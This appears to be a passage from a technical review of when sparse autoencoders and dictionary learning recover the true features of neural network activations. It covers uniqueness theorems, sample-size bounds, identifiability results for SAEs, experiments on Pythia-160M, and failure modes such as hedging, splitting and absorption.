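For k = 1 the proof is short and needs only m samples, one nonzero multiple of each atom. Let D have atoms a₁, …, aₘ. The spark condition now means that no atom is zero and no two are parallel. Suppose D′ also has m atoms and gives each sample a 1-sparse code. Then each aᵢ is a nonzero multiple of some atom of D′, because aᵢ is not zero. Two atoms of D can't be multiples of the same atom of D′, because they would be parallel. So the m atoms of D correspond to the m atoms of D′ one to one, and D′ is D reordered and rescaled. Rewriting a sample's D′ code in terms of D therefore gives a 1-sparse code for the same sample. By the spark condition, this equals the sample's original code in D.

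For larger k, a sample no longer reveals an atom directly, so Hillar and Sommer match subspaces instead. When k = 2, each pair of atoms in D spans a plane. If that plane contains more samples than D′ has pairs of atoms, at least two samples use the same pair from D′. Those two samples are not parallel, so they span the plane, and the pair from D′ spans it too. Since both dictionaries have the same number of pairs, their planes match one to one.

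If two different pairs from D′ share an atom a′, the matching planes of D are different and both contain a′, so they meet in the line through a′. The spark condition implies that two planes of D meet only in the span of the atoms they share, so these two planes share exactly one atom, and a′ is a multiple of it. For k = 3, the same step leads from three-dimensional subspaces to planes, and so on for larger k.

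### How many samples the proofs need

These theorems are impractical as a check on real data because there are too many possible supports. With m = 4,096 and k = 40, there are about 10⁹⁶. The conditions of Aharon and colleagues require about 10⁹⁸ samples, and the general theorem of Hillar and Sommer requires more than 10¹⁹⁴. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion activations, which could cover only a negligible fraction of the supports.

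These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with far fewer samples, but nobody knows how many are needed in general.

Cohen and Gillis obtained much smaller numbers for dictionaries that are not overcomplete, meaning the atoms are linearly independent and so m is at most d. They call each subspace spanned by all atoms but one a hyperplane, so there are m hyperplanes. A k-sparse sample lies in at least m − k of them, one for each atom it doesn't use.

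Suppose a hyperplane H of D contains n samples, any m − 1 of which are linearly independent. In a second dictionary, any hyperplane other than H contains at most m − 2 of these samples, because m − 1 of them would span H. If H is not one of the second dictionary's m hyperplanes, those hyperplanes contain at most m(m − 2) samples, counting a sample once for each hyperplane it lies in. Each sample lies in at least m − k of them, so n is at most m(m − 2)/(m − k). If n is larger than this, H must belong to both dictionaries. If this holds for every hyperplane of D, the two dictionaries have the same hyperplanes, and the intersections of these hyperplanes determine the atoms.

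The total number of samples is of order m³/(m − k)². For m = 4,096 and codes in which a tenth of the latents are zero, about 409,000 well-spread samples could be enough, even though there are about 10⁵⁷⁷ supports. However, the theorem is of little use for very sparse codes. With k = 40, it requires 4,135 samples in each hyperplane, but at most 4,134 samples that sparse can meet its independence condition, because no more than m − 2 of them may leave out any one further atom. Other results cover very sparse codes by assuming that the codes are random. According to Cohen and Gillis, these results need roughly m log m samples when k is at most of order √m, or about 34,000 for m = 4,096, ignoring constants. An efficient algorithm can then find the dictionary.

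Cohen and Gillis also show that the arrangement of the samples matters as well as their number. When m = 3 and k = 2, each sample lies in one of three planes. They constructed nine samples, three in each plane, that two different dictionaries fit exactly, which disproved a published uniqueness theorem. Nine samples do determine the dictionary if four lie in the first plane, three in the second and two in the third. The ambiguous arrangement would almost never arise from random data, but activations are not random in this sense.

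### Noise and surplus atoms

All these results assume exact data and a known width. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) drops both assumptions. It also doesn't require every support to occur. The data must contain a collection of supports, each with k atoms, in which every atom belongs to exactly r supports and the supports containing an atom have only that atom in common. For k = 40, we can place the atoms in a ring and use every run of 40 neighbours as a support, so r = 40. For m = 4,096 and k = 64, we can arrange the atoms in a 64 × 64 square and use its rows and columns as supports, so r = 2.

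Suppose the analyst fits a dictionary D′ with m′ atoms, and its k-sparse codes reproduce every sample to within a small error. Garfinkle and Hillar proved that m′ can't be less than m. If m′(r − 1) < mr, then D′ contains at least

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the original atoms, up to scale and an error proportional to the error in the samples. With the correct width, it contains all of them.

A counting argument explains the formula in the noiseless case. As before, each support of D matches a support of D′ with the same span, so the matched supports of D′ have mr places for atoms in total. No atom of D′ can fill more than r places, because more than r supports of D have no atom in common and their spans meet only at zero. An atom that fills exactly r places must lie in the span of the one atom that those r supports share, so it is a copy of it. If p atoms of D′ are copies, the others fill at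 most r − 1 places each, and

mr ≤ pr + (m′ − p)(r − 1).

Solving for p gives the bound.

A small example shows how adding an extra atom to a dictionary can cause an original atom to be lost. Let D have four independent atoms, and let the samples use only the pairs (a₁, a₂), (a₃, a₄), (a₁, a₃) and (a₂, a₄), so that r = 2. A dictionary of five atoms can keep a₁, a₂ and a₃ but replace a₄ with the mixtures a₂ + a₄ and a₃ + a₄. Every sample still has an exact code with two active atoms. Three of the four original atoms survive, the number the formula guarantees. Some of these codes need negative latents, which the theorem allows but a ReLU would not.

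The table gives the guaranteed number of recovered atoms for m = 4,096.

| Fitted width m′ | Surplus atoms | r = 2 | r = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 4,146 | 50 | 4,046 | 2,146 |
| 4,201 | 105 | 3,991 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 904 | 3,192 | none |
| 8,191 | 4,095 | 1 | none |

With r = 2, the analyst can almost double the width without losing the guarantee. With r = 40, the surplus must stay below 2.6%, because each extra atom can leave 39 of the original atoms unrecovered. More varied data can only help, because the theorem holds for any suitable collection of supports in the data, including one with a smaller r. Developers rarely know the true width this precisely. The four widths of the ready-made Gemma SAEs are each about four times the last, so even with r = 2, at most one of them could fall within the guaranteed range. Wider dictionaries may still contain the true atoms,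 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

D need not satisfy the full spark condition, because only the supports that occur in the samples matter. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with k = 2 and the atoms e₁, …, e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Four of these six atoms are linearly dependent, so some 2-sparse codes are ambiguous. But if the atoms are arranged in a ring and the samples use only neighbouring pairs, no sample has two different codes that use allowed pairs, and the dictionary is still identifiable. This is encouraging for language, where most combinations of features never occur.

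The proof still requires too many samples. The ring has only 4,096 supports instead of 10⁹⁶, but each one needs more than (k − 1)·C(m′, k) samples, which is again about 10⁹⁸. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in simulations with small collections, the matching step nearly always succeeded with a small fraction of the required number.

The errors must also be small for every sample. The GPT-2 SAE described earlier explains 93% of the variance, so its typical error is about √0.07, or 26%, of the length of a centred activation. If much of that error consists of weak features that the code leaves out, the activations are only approximately sparse, and the theorem applies only if the omitted part is below the theorem's noise limit. That limit depends on the unknown dictionary and is generally impractical to compute.

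### Features that always occur together

If two features always occur together, their atoms violate the requirement that an atom's supports have only that atom in common. The two atoms span a plane, and if the features' strengths vary independently, any two directions in that plane describe the data equally well.

The requirement also fails if one feature implies another. Suppose every activation with the feature "bird" also has "animal", but not the reverse, and their atoms are a_bird and a_animal. For any number c, we can replace a_bird by a_bird + c·a_animal and reduce the latent for "animal" by c times the latent for "bird". The new code has no more active atoms than the old one, so the data can determine the direction for "animal", which also occurs alone, but not the direction for "bird". If the ratio of the two strengths is constant, one choice of c makes the "animal" latent zero whenever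 a bird is present. Minimizing L0 favours that choice over the hierarchical code described earlier.

### Finding the dictionary

A uniqueness theorem applies to a dictionary that already fits the data with k-sparse codes, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Bruckstein and colleagues state that no general practical algorithm exists for doing so. Even checking the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every dictionary. An SAE trained by gradient descent may stop at a dictionary with higher error or denser codes, to which the theorems don't apply.

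Local recovery results address part of this problem by showing that a training criterion has an optimum at or near the true dictionary, so an algorithm starting close enough could find it. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (Schnass, 2013) studies the total squared error when each sample uses its best k atoms. A TopK SAE minimizes the same error, except that an encoder chooses its codes. Schnass assumed that the atoms cover all directions evenly and that the latents have random signs and a random order. If the latents also become small enough after the k largest, the criterion has a local minimum within a distance of order m/N^(1/4) from D. The proof requires N/log N to be of order m³d. For m = 4,096 and d = 512, that is about 3.5 × 10¹³ before constants, which is still thousands of times more than eight billion but far less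 than 10⁹⁸.

Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, used a different criterion and proved local recovery for k up to order 1/μ², where earlier results had stopped at order 1/μ. For some dictionaries this exceeds the spark limit. One such dictionary, in 1,024 dimensions, combines the coordinate vectors with the perpendicular columns of a Hadamard matrix whose entries are ±1/32. The coherence μ is 1/32, so 1/μ² is 1,024. But 32 of the coordinate vectors have the same sum as 32 of the Hadamard columns, so the spark condition fails at k = 32. With random signs, such coincidences are rare enough for the dictionary to remain locally identifiable. For a typical random dictionary, whose spark limit is d/2, it isn't clear that the order 1/μ² bound exceeds that limit, because the constants are unknown.

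Both local results allow approximate sparsity, but they need a gap between the k-th largest latent and the next. Schnass gives an example without this gap. The true atoms are perpendicular, each sample contains two of them at equal strength with random signs, and the analyst assumes k = 1. Tilting one atom slightly towards another improves the fit for samples that contain both with the same sign. The fit for every other sample stays the same, because each still contains an untilted atom that fits it as well as before. The true dictionary is therefore not a local optimum, and the fit keeps improving until the tilted atom lies halfway between the two features.

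## Whether sparse autoencoders meet the conditions for uniqueness

The uniqueness theorems assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most k atoms and that the analyst finds the best such code for each one. An SAE differs in four ways. Its encoder makes a quick estimate of the code instead of solving for it, its latents usually can't be negative, its reconstructions leave a residual, and the activations may not be sparse sums at all. Several recent papers extend the theory to SAEs, but under assumptions that SAEs are far from meeting on real activations.

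### What a one-pass encoder can't compute

Solving for an optimal code for each activation separately is slow, so an SAE learns a single function, the encoder, that turns any activation into a code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this amortized inference. The amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than optimal ones. It is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

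The three directions at 120° show how a gap arises even when codes are unique. Suppose each activation x is a sum of at most two of a₁, a₂ and a₃, with nonnegative latents. The three pairs of atoms divide the plane into three sectors, so every activation has exactly one such code. The latent for a₁ should be positive everywhere except in the sector between a₂ and a₃. A ReLU latent can't match this, because it is positive only on one side of a straight line. A TopK encoder with k = 2 can pick the right pair of atoms, but it gets their values wrong. The correct latent for a₁ is a different linear function of x when a₂ is also active than when a₃ is, but the encoder has only one set of weights for a₁.

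O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when m exceeds d, one linear layer followed by a sparsifying function can't in general recover every k-sparse code. The three directions with k = 1 are an exception. According to O'Neill and colleagues, earlier proofs that such encoders do recover codes apply to most codes from a suitable random distribution, or to encoders that start near the right one, while theirs covers the worst case. Encoders that refine their codes over several steps can come close to the optimum, but Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, leave open which of these methods could handle tens of millions of latents.

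### Opposite atoms and curved data

An SAE with nonnegative latents needs two atoms, a and −a, to represent a direction that the network uses with both positive and negative signs. Nelson and colleagues note that trained SAEs often contain such pairs, which wastes up to half of the dictionary. The classical theorems, which allow negative latents, don't apply to an SAE with exactly opposite atoms, because these are linearly dependent. The spark is then 2, and the spark condition fails even for k = 1. The AbsTopK function removes the need for these pairs by keeping the k scores that are largest in absolute value, with their signs.

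The possibility that activations aren't sparse sums is harder to deal with. Nelson and colleagues picture the activations as a curved surface, without assuming that a true dictionary exists. The SAE covers this surface with flat patches, one for each set of atoms that are active together (a support). They ask whether two trained SAEs would end up with the same patches. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) also doesn't assume that the data are sparse, and studies the constraints that any optimal dictionary must satisfy.

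### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

For Nelson and colleagues, an SAE is nearly identifiable only if independent runs agree on both the atoms and the latents. Their first theorem shows that agreement on the atoms isn't enough. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous encoder with at most k active latents has a rival that gives equally good reconstructions from different latents. The smallest case has k = 2 and four atoms in a plane:

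e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), u = (2, 1)/√5, v = (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) can be written as either 3e₁ + 3e₂ or √5u + √5v. Both codes are exact and nonnegative, and they share no atoms. Two training runs could therefore learn the same four atoms and still use entirely different ones to encode this activation.

For larger k, the construction puts all the atoms in one k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, such a dictionary could reconstruct only 40 of an activation's 768 dimensions, so nobody would want to use it. The theorem proves that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show how often trained SAEs have this problem.

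### When two SAEs must agree

Restricted isometry would rule out this ambiguity, but it has to hold for every small set of atoms, and there are too many of these sets to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets that occur in the data. The dictionary satisfies approximate restricted isometry (aRIP) at level δ if, for every pair of activations, ‖Dz‖² is within a fraction δ of ‖z‖² for every code z that uses only atoms active in at least one of the two.

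An analyst can measure this. Let G be the matrix of cosines between the atoms in S. If the atoms are perpendicular, its eigenvalues λᵢ are all 1, and δ is the largest deviation from 1. Nelson and colleagues compute the average squared deviation instead:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)².

This takes little enough compute to use as a penalty during training. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R is about 0.10. But a low R doesn't guarantee a low δ. If two of the 80 atoms are identical and the rest are perpendicular, R is only 0.025, but δ is 1 and the two copies can't be distinguished using the data.

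Their main theorem says that two SAEs trained on the same data must nearly agree if both satisfy these conditions:

- aRIP holds with δ below 1.
- For each atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common.
- Within each support, the latents vary freely enough to fill a region of k-dimensional space.
- The activations are bounded, and the reconstruction error is below a fixed limit for every activation.

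If enough varied activations share one support in the first SAE and one in the second, the two corresponding patches must nearly coincide. The intersections of the patches then determine which atoms match, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof. The atoms and latents of the two SAEs therefore agree up to order and sign, with differences proportional to the reconstruction error.

Nelson and colleagues corrected the third condition after their paper was accepted. While formalizing the proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that the original condition was too weak. It guaranteed varied activations that share a support in the first SAE, but the proof needs them to share a support in the second SAE too. The new condition repairs the proof, though they prove that step by hand rather than in Lean. The new condition fails if, for example, two latents in a support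 always have the same ratio. They consider such cases pathological.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. The error may not exceed

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures how varied the codes within a support are. For activations of length one and k = 40, this limit is below 0.007, even if the atoms in S are perpendicular and the codes are as varied as possible. In the experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the ordinary TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.41, roughly sixty times the limit. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these SAEs.

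### Agreement on synthetic data and on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. The first is AbsTopK, and the second is the penalty on R. The third is a multistep encoder, which starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← AbsTopK(Cz + E(x − b))

five times. The learned matrix C lets the active atoms correct each other's scores, which a one-pass encoder can't do.

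All the SAEs had d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40. The synthetic activations were exact sums of 40 atoms from a known random dictionary. To compare two runs, Nelson and colleagues paired the atoms from one run with those from the other and averaged the cosines. They measured code overlap as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. They also recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy solver that adds one atom at a time, to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary.

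| | Squared error | Similarity of atoms | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, greedy solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic** | | | | |
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| with penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| with multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
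| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| with multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes makes an unstable SAE almost perfectly reproducible. The AbsTopK row shows the encoder's role. The two dictionaries are already similar, and the greedy solver finds nearly the same codes with both, but the SAEs' own encoders agree on only about 26 of 40 active latents. The multistep encoder closes this gap, even though its typical error of about 0.03 is still above the theorem's limit. The conditions are therefore sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

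The synthetic test favours AbsTopK because the true latents can be negative. A TopK SAE would need 8,192 atoms to represent 4,096 such features, but it had only 4,096. In a harder test where the true atoms formed clusters, the full set of changes raised the similarity of the atoms from 0.633 to 0.932 and the code overlap from 0.149 to 0.873.

On Pythia, the multistep encoder gives the lowest error but also the least agreement between runs on which latents are active. Two runs share about 22 of 40 active latents, compared with 23 for TopK and 31 for AbsTopK alone. The multistep encoder's runs agree better than TopK's if we compare the values of the latents. The distance between the codes of two runs, relative to their length, is 0.297 with the multistep encoder and 0.492 with TopK. Activations from the image model DINOv2 give similar results, except that the penalty increases the code overlap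 there.

The greedy solver also does worse than the SAE's own encoder on Pythia, although it did better on the synthetic data. Nelson and colleagues infer that a dictionary can be stable without being well conditioned, since a solver should do at least as well as the encoder if the atoms determine the codes. The penalty's effect supports this inference, because it raises the solver's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 while the atoms become slightly less similar.

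They attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimization, because the multistep encoder fits the activations better and so is expressive enough. They add that 4,096 atoms may be too few. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums. Many dictionaries could then fit about equally well, and a more flexible encoder would have more ways to use them. This explanation deserves as much attention as the other two, because the same training method works almost perfectly on data that are sparse sums.

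Stability didn't make the SAEs more useful in this study either. AbsTopK had the most stable atoms and codes on Pythia, but it scored worst on three of four downstream tests, although some of the differences were tiny.

### When the number of features is unknown

Nelson and colleagues compare SAEs of equal width. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) assume that true features exist but not that the analyst knows their number, m. They call the features identifiable if any other dictionary that explains the data, of any width m′, either matches them or splits them. If it splits them, the wider dictionary's atoms fall into separate groups, and a positive combination of the atoms in each group gives one true feature. The true dictionary is therefore the smallest that explains the data.

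They prove this for activations that are exact sums of features with nonnegative latents. The number of active features must stay bounded as m grows, each feature must have a substantial average strength when present, and the features must be nearly perpendicular. The proof uses weighted sums of activations in which all features but one almost vanish.

A further condition limits how often features occur together. Among the activations that contain a given feature, the share that also contains any other particular feature must be far below 1/√m, which is 1.6% for m = 4,096 features. Language often violates this condition. For example, every text about birds is also about animals. The theorem rules out only competing dictionaries that satisfy the same conditions, so there could still be one whose atoms often occur together. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply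 as the share approached 1/√m, or 6%, which suggests that the limit reflects a real difficulty in recovering features that often occur together.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a particular training method finds the features if the atoms are random and all features are similarly common. The method adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent is active on a chosen fraction p of activations. After training, every true feature has at least one latent whose weights point along it. The theorem doesn't cover what the remaining latents represent.

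If the k features in an activation are equally strong, the proof requires roughly m(1/p)ᵏ latents. For m = 384, k = 3 and p = 0.01, that is nearly 400 million, but simulations of this size succeeded with about a thousand. The proof requires so many because it assumes that latents learn independently, so some must start near each feature by chance. In actual training, once one latent learns a feature, that feature disappears from the residual and the other latents learn something else.

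The method works best when p is between a feature's frequency f and about √f. For real networks, Chen and colleagues therefore divide the latents into groups with different values of p. On activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, this gave more consistent atoms than TopK, but an ordinary L1 penalty gave even more consistent atoms in three of four comparisons.

### The right atoms with the wrong latents

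Even an SAE with the correct dictionary can misreport which features are present. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simple SAE with no offsets, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. For true features arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, they argue that the true atoms minimize the reconstruction error, but the latents can still be wrong.

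Suppose three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and their atoms a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three directions at 120° to each other. The SAE returns latents of 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses the second and third features and underestimates the first. A better encoder would only partly fix this. The three atoms sum to zero, so the same activation is also 0.4a₁ + 0.2a₂, and an exact sparse solver would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The one-pass encoder causes the difference between these two codes. The rest of the error is unavoidable, because the activation doesn't contain the information needed to recover the original strengths.

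Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs generally can't recover the features fully. The exception is extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together. In that limit, they state that the optimal SAE is unique and recovers both atoms and latents if all atoms are at least 90° apart. Neither condition is realistic. Cui and colleagues themselves use SAEs with 32 latents active together on Pythia-160M. And at most 2d directions in d dimensions can all be at least 90° apart, which would allow only 1,536 features for that model.

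The uniqueness claim also requires a limit on the number of active latents, but their loss doesn't impose one. Without a sparsity penalty, a ReLU SAE can reconstruct every activation exactly using any d perpendicular directions and their opposites as atoms. With 2d latents, every rotation of these atoms is therefore optimal, whatever the true features are.

Their remedy is to give less weight in the reconstruction error to activation coordinates that mix many features, because errors in those coordinates are weaker evidence of whether the latents are right. Nobody knows how mixed a coordinate is, so they use its variance as a proxy, treating high variance as a sign that it mixes fewer features. On synthetic data, this brought the latents closer to the true features when sparsity was low.

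On Pythia-160M, Cui and colleagues scored each latent by how well a language model could predict its activity from a short description. The weighting raised the average score across the twelve layers by 3.8 percentage points. This suggests the latents became easier to describe, but it doesn't show that they came closer to the network's own features. Cui and colleagues advise treating SAEs as tools for approximation.

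### Why activations might be sparse sums

The theories of recovery assume that activations are linear in the true features. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training would produce such activations. In their model, m hidden variables z generate each input, and the probabilities of its possible labels are softmax(Wz), where W is a fixed matrix and the softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. A network learns to predict the labels by computing an activation with d coordinates, then applying its own linear map and a softmax. Let r be the rank of W, the number of independent directions in z that affect the labels.

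If d is at least r, the best possible network reproduces the label probabilities exactly. The logarithm of the ratio of two label probabilities is linear in z in the true model and linear in the activation in the network. The two functions must be equal for every pair of labels, so the part of the activation that affects the predictions must equal Az for some matrix A. This result applies to the layer just before the softmax, not to the intermediate layers that SAEs often analyse.

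The matrix A may mix the hidden variables arbitrarily. But if z is k-sparse and the r measurements of z that determine the labels satisfy the spark condition, then A satisfies it too, because A and those measurements map the same vectors to zero. Anyone who knows A can then recover z. An analyst training an SAE doesn't know A and has to learn it as a dictionary, so all the conditions for a unique dictionary apply again.

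In a simulation with 16 hidden variables and 8 dimensions, a sparse solver that was given A recovered the variables almost perfectly for k = 1, 2 and 3. With dictionary learning, which also estimates A, the recovered variables had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones for k = 1, and clearly less for larger k. When k = 1 and the data are exact, the dictionary is unique once every atom has appeared, so the imperfect recovery in that case probably comes from the learning algorithm.

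If d is smaller than r, Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network is generally not linear in z. In simulations with r = 8, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one whenever d was below 8, and both were nearly perfect when d was 8 or more. For a language model, r could in principle approach the size of the vocabulary, which is about 50,000 for GPT-2, where d = 768. The proof assumes that z can take every value in some region of m-dimensional space, which k-sparse variables can't, so it doesn't settle the case that matters most for superposition.

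Their tests on real activations used single neurons, not SAEs, so the results don't show whether sparse dictionary learning recovers hidden variables. They reasoned that if a neuron has isolated one hidden variable, it should be easy to interpret and have a close counterpart in other networks. The two properties were positively correlated for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, and more weakly for GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. In the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant. These results are weak evidence for the theory, because a neuron that responds to something common and conspicuous in the inputs might have both properties even if it hasn't isolated a hidden variable.

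### Which assumptions an analyst can check

| | Data | Atoms | Training | Checkable on a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Varied supports and latents | aRIP with δ < 1 | Very small error on every activation | Largely, on a sample |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact sums of a few features that rarely occur together | Nearly perpendicular; random for the training result | Extremely wide SAE, suitable offsets | Width and offsets only |
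| Cui and colleagues | Exact sums, almost never two features at once | At least 90° apart | Lowest possible loss | No |
| Zhou and Klindt | Sparse variables, labels that depend on at most d directions | Spark condition | Lowest possible loss for the network itself | No |

The conditions of Nelson and colleagues concern the trained SAEs, so an analyst can measure the errors, list the supports and compute the eigenvalues of G for sampled pairs of activations. A sample can show that the conditions fail, as the error on Pythia does, but it can't prove that they hold for every activation.

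The other theories make assumptions about the true features, which nobody can observe. An analyst can still measure how often the learned atoms are active together and how close their directions are. But these measurements may be misleading, because if an SAE has merged two features into one atom, they won't show that the two features occur together. Nobody can verify that training reached the lowest possible loss either, although if two runs end with different losses, at least one of them didn't reach it.

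## What a wrong width or sparsity does to the learned features

The width and L0 of an SAE are partly guesses, because nobody knows how many features a real network has or how many are active at once. A wrong guess leaves out some features or adds useless atoms, and it also changes what the other atoms represent.

### Too few atoms

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when an SAE has fewer atoms than there are features, its atoms also pick up pieces of the omitted features, if these are correlated with the features the atoms represent. They call this hedging.

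In the simplest case, a single atom has to represent two perpendicular features of strength one. Suppose the first is "animal", present in 25% of activations, and the second is "bird", present in 20% of those and never without "animal". An atom along "animal" has a squared error of 1 when "bird" is present and 0 otherwise, so its average error is 0.05. Adding 0.24 units of "bird" for each unit of "animal" introduces a small error when "animal" occurs alone, but reduces the error by much more when both occur, so the average falls to 0.038. The trained SAE learned about the same mixture. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because "bird" never occurs without "animal" and the mixed latent is therefore active no more often than the pure one.

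If the second feature can also occur alone, but is more likely when the first is present, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent the mixing. If the second feature is less likely when the first is present, the atom includes a negative amount of it, and the penalty doesn't help. If the two features are independent, the atom is correct, but the offset b includes the average of the missing feature.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, added 64 atoms to each and continued training. If the old atoms had contained pieces of the features that the new atoms represent, the additional training should remove those pieces. They measured how far the old atoms moved within the space spanned by the new atoms, relative to a copy trained equally long without additions, and subtracted the same quantity for 64 random directions. The result was much higher at widths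 of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tested. In a separate test, they added one atom to an SAE with 8,192. The new atom responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old atom that lost the most in that direction responded to the HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

The old atoms may have been correct despite this movement. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge correlated features, and a merged atom then describes the network correctly.

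### Too many atoms

In a dictionary that is too wide, some atoms end up dead and others split a feature that one atom could represent. For example, Bricken and colleagues found an atom for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a wider dictionary, three atoms replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Such a split may reflect real distinctions, but it can also happen without any. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. For sparsity penalty weights up to about 7, a random dictionary of 1,000 atoms had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two atoms. This result holds for unlimited data, so a larger sample wouldn't favour the two atoms. However, the points also vary within each cloud, and the extra atoms can help reconstruct that variation.

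A feature with a continuous range of values can use up many atoms. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, an example of a feature manifold (a curve or surface that represents a single feature). As they added atoms, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. Neighbouring atoms on such a circle are near-duplicates, which description length penalizes but the usual SAE loss doesn't.

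### Features in a hierarchy

Absorption affects pairs of features where one implies the other and both have an atom. For example, if the "bird" atom also includes the "animal" direction, the "animal" latent is unnecessary when there is a bird. An SAE can switch the "animal" latent off in those cases by subtracting the "bird" direction from that latent's encoder weights. If the two directions are perpendicular and both features have strength one, the "bird" latent alone reconstructs the activation exactly with a value of 1.41. Two separate latents would sum to 2, so absorption lowers the L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k active latents for something else.

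The "animal" latent now means "animal, except birds", although its strongest examples still look like a clean animal feature. Shi and colleagues report a case from the paper that first described absorption. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent detects words that start with S but is inactive on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word is active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. Removing the first-letter direction from the "short" latent eliminated the effect, so this latent had absorbed the first-letter information. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity, but they all come from this one spelling task and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

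| | Hedging | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual condition | Too few atoms, correlated features | Many atoms | Many atoms, one feature implies another |
| Incentive | Lower error | Sparser codes or lower error | Sparser codes |
| Result | One atom mixes several features | Several atoms share one feature | A general latent has gaps |

An analyst therefore can't avoid all three by making the dictionary narrower or wider.

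### A toy model with a known L0

Even an SAE with the right width learns mixtures if its L0 is wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrates this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, whose occurrences are randomly correlated. Their frequencies fall linearly from 34.5% to 5%. The reported true L0, the average number of features present, is 11, although these frequencies add up to 9.9. The experiment uses BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the highest scores across a batch of activations, so k is an average and can be a fraction.

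With 50 atoms and an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every atom was a mixture of features, and the atoms for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some atoms were mixtures but many were correct.

When L0 is too low, the mixtures give a lower reconstruction error than the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also restricted to 5 active latents, had 4.88. To see why, suppose an activation contains features i and j with strengths sᵢ and sⱼ, but only the latent for i is active because k is too small. Tilting atom i by a small amount t towards feature j lowers the squared error by about 2t·sᵢsⱼ. On activations where no feature is left out in this way, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to t², so a small enough tilt lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso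 conclude that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. Schnass's example with two features and k = 1 has the same problem.

Their proof assumes an SAE without an offset b and implies that features mix positively whenever they occur together and one is left out. In the experiments, where the SAEs had an offset, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The offset probably absorbs the average of the omitted features, as it does in hedging with independent features, so that only the correlations remain. Negative mixing could be common in language, because most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature.

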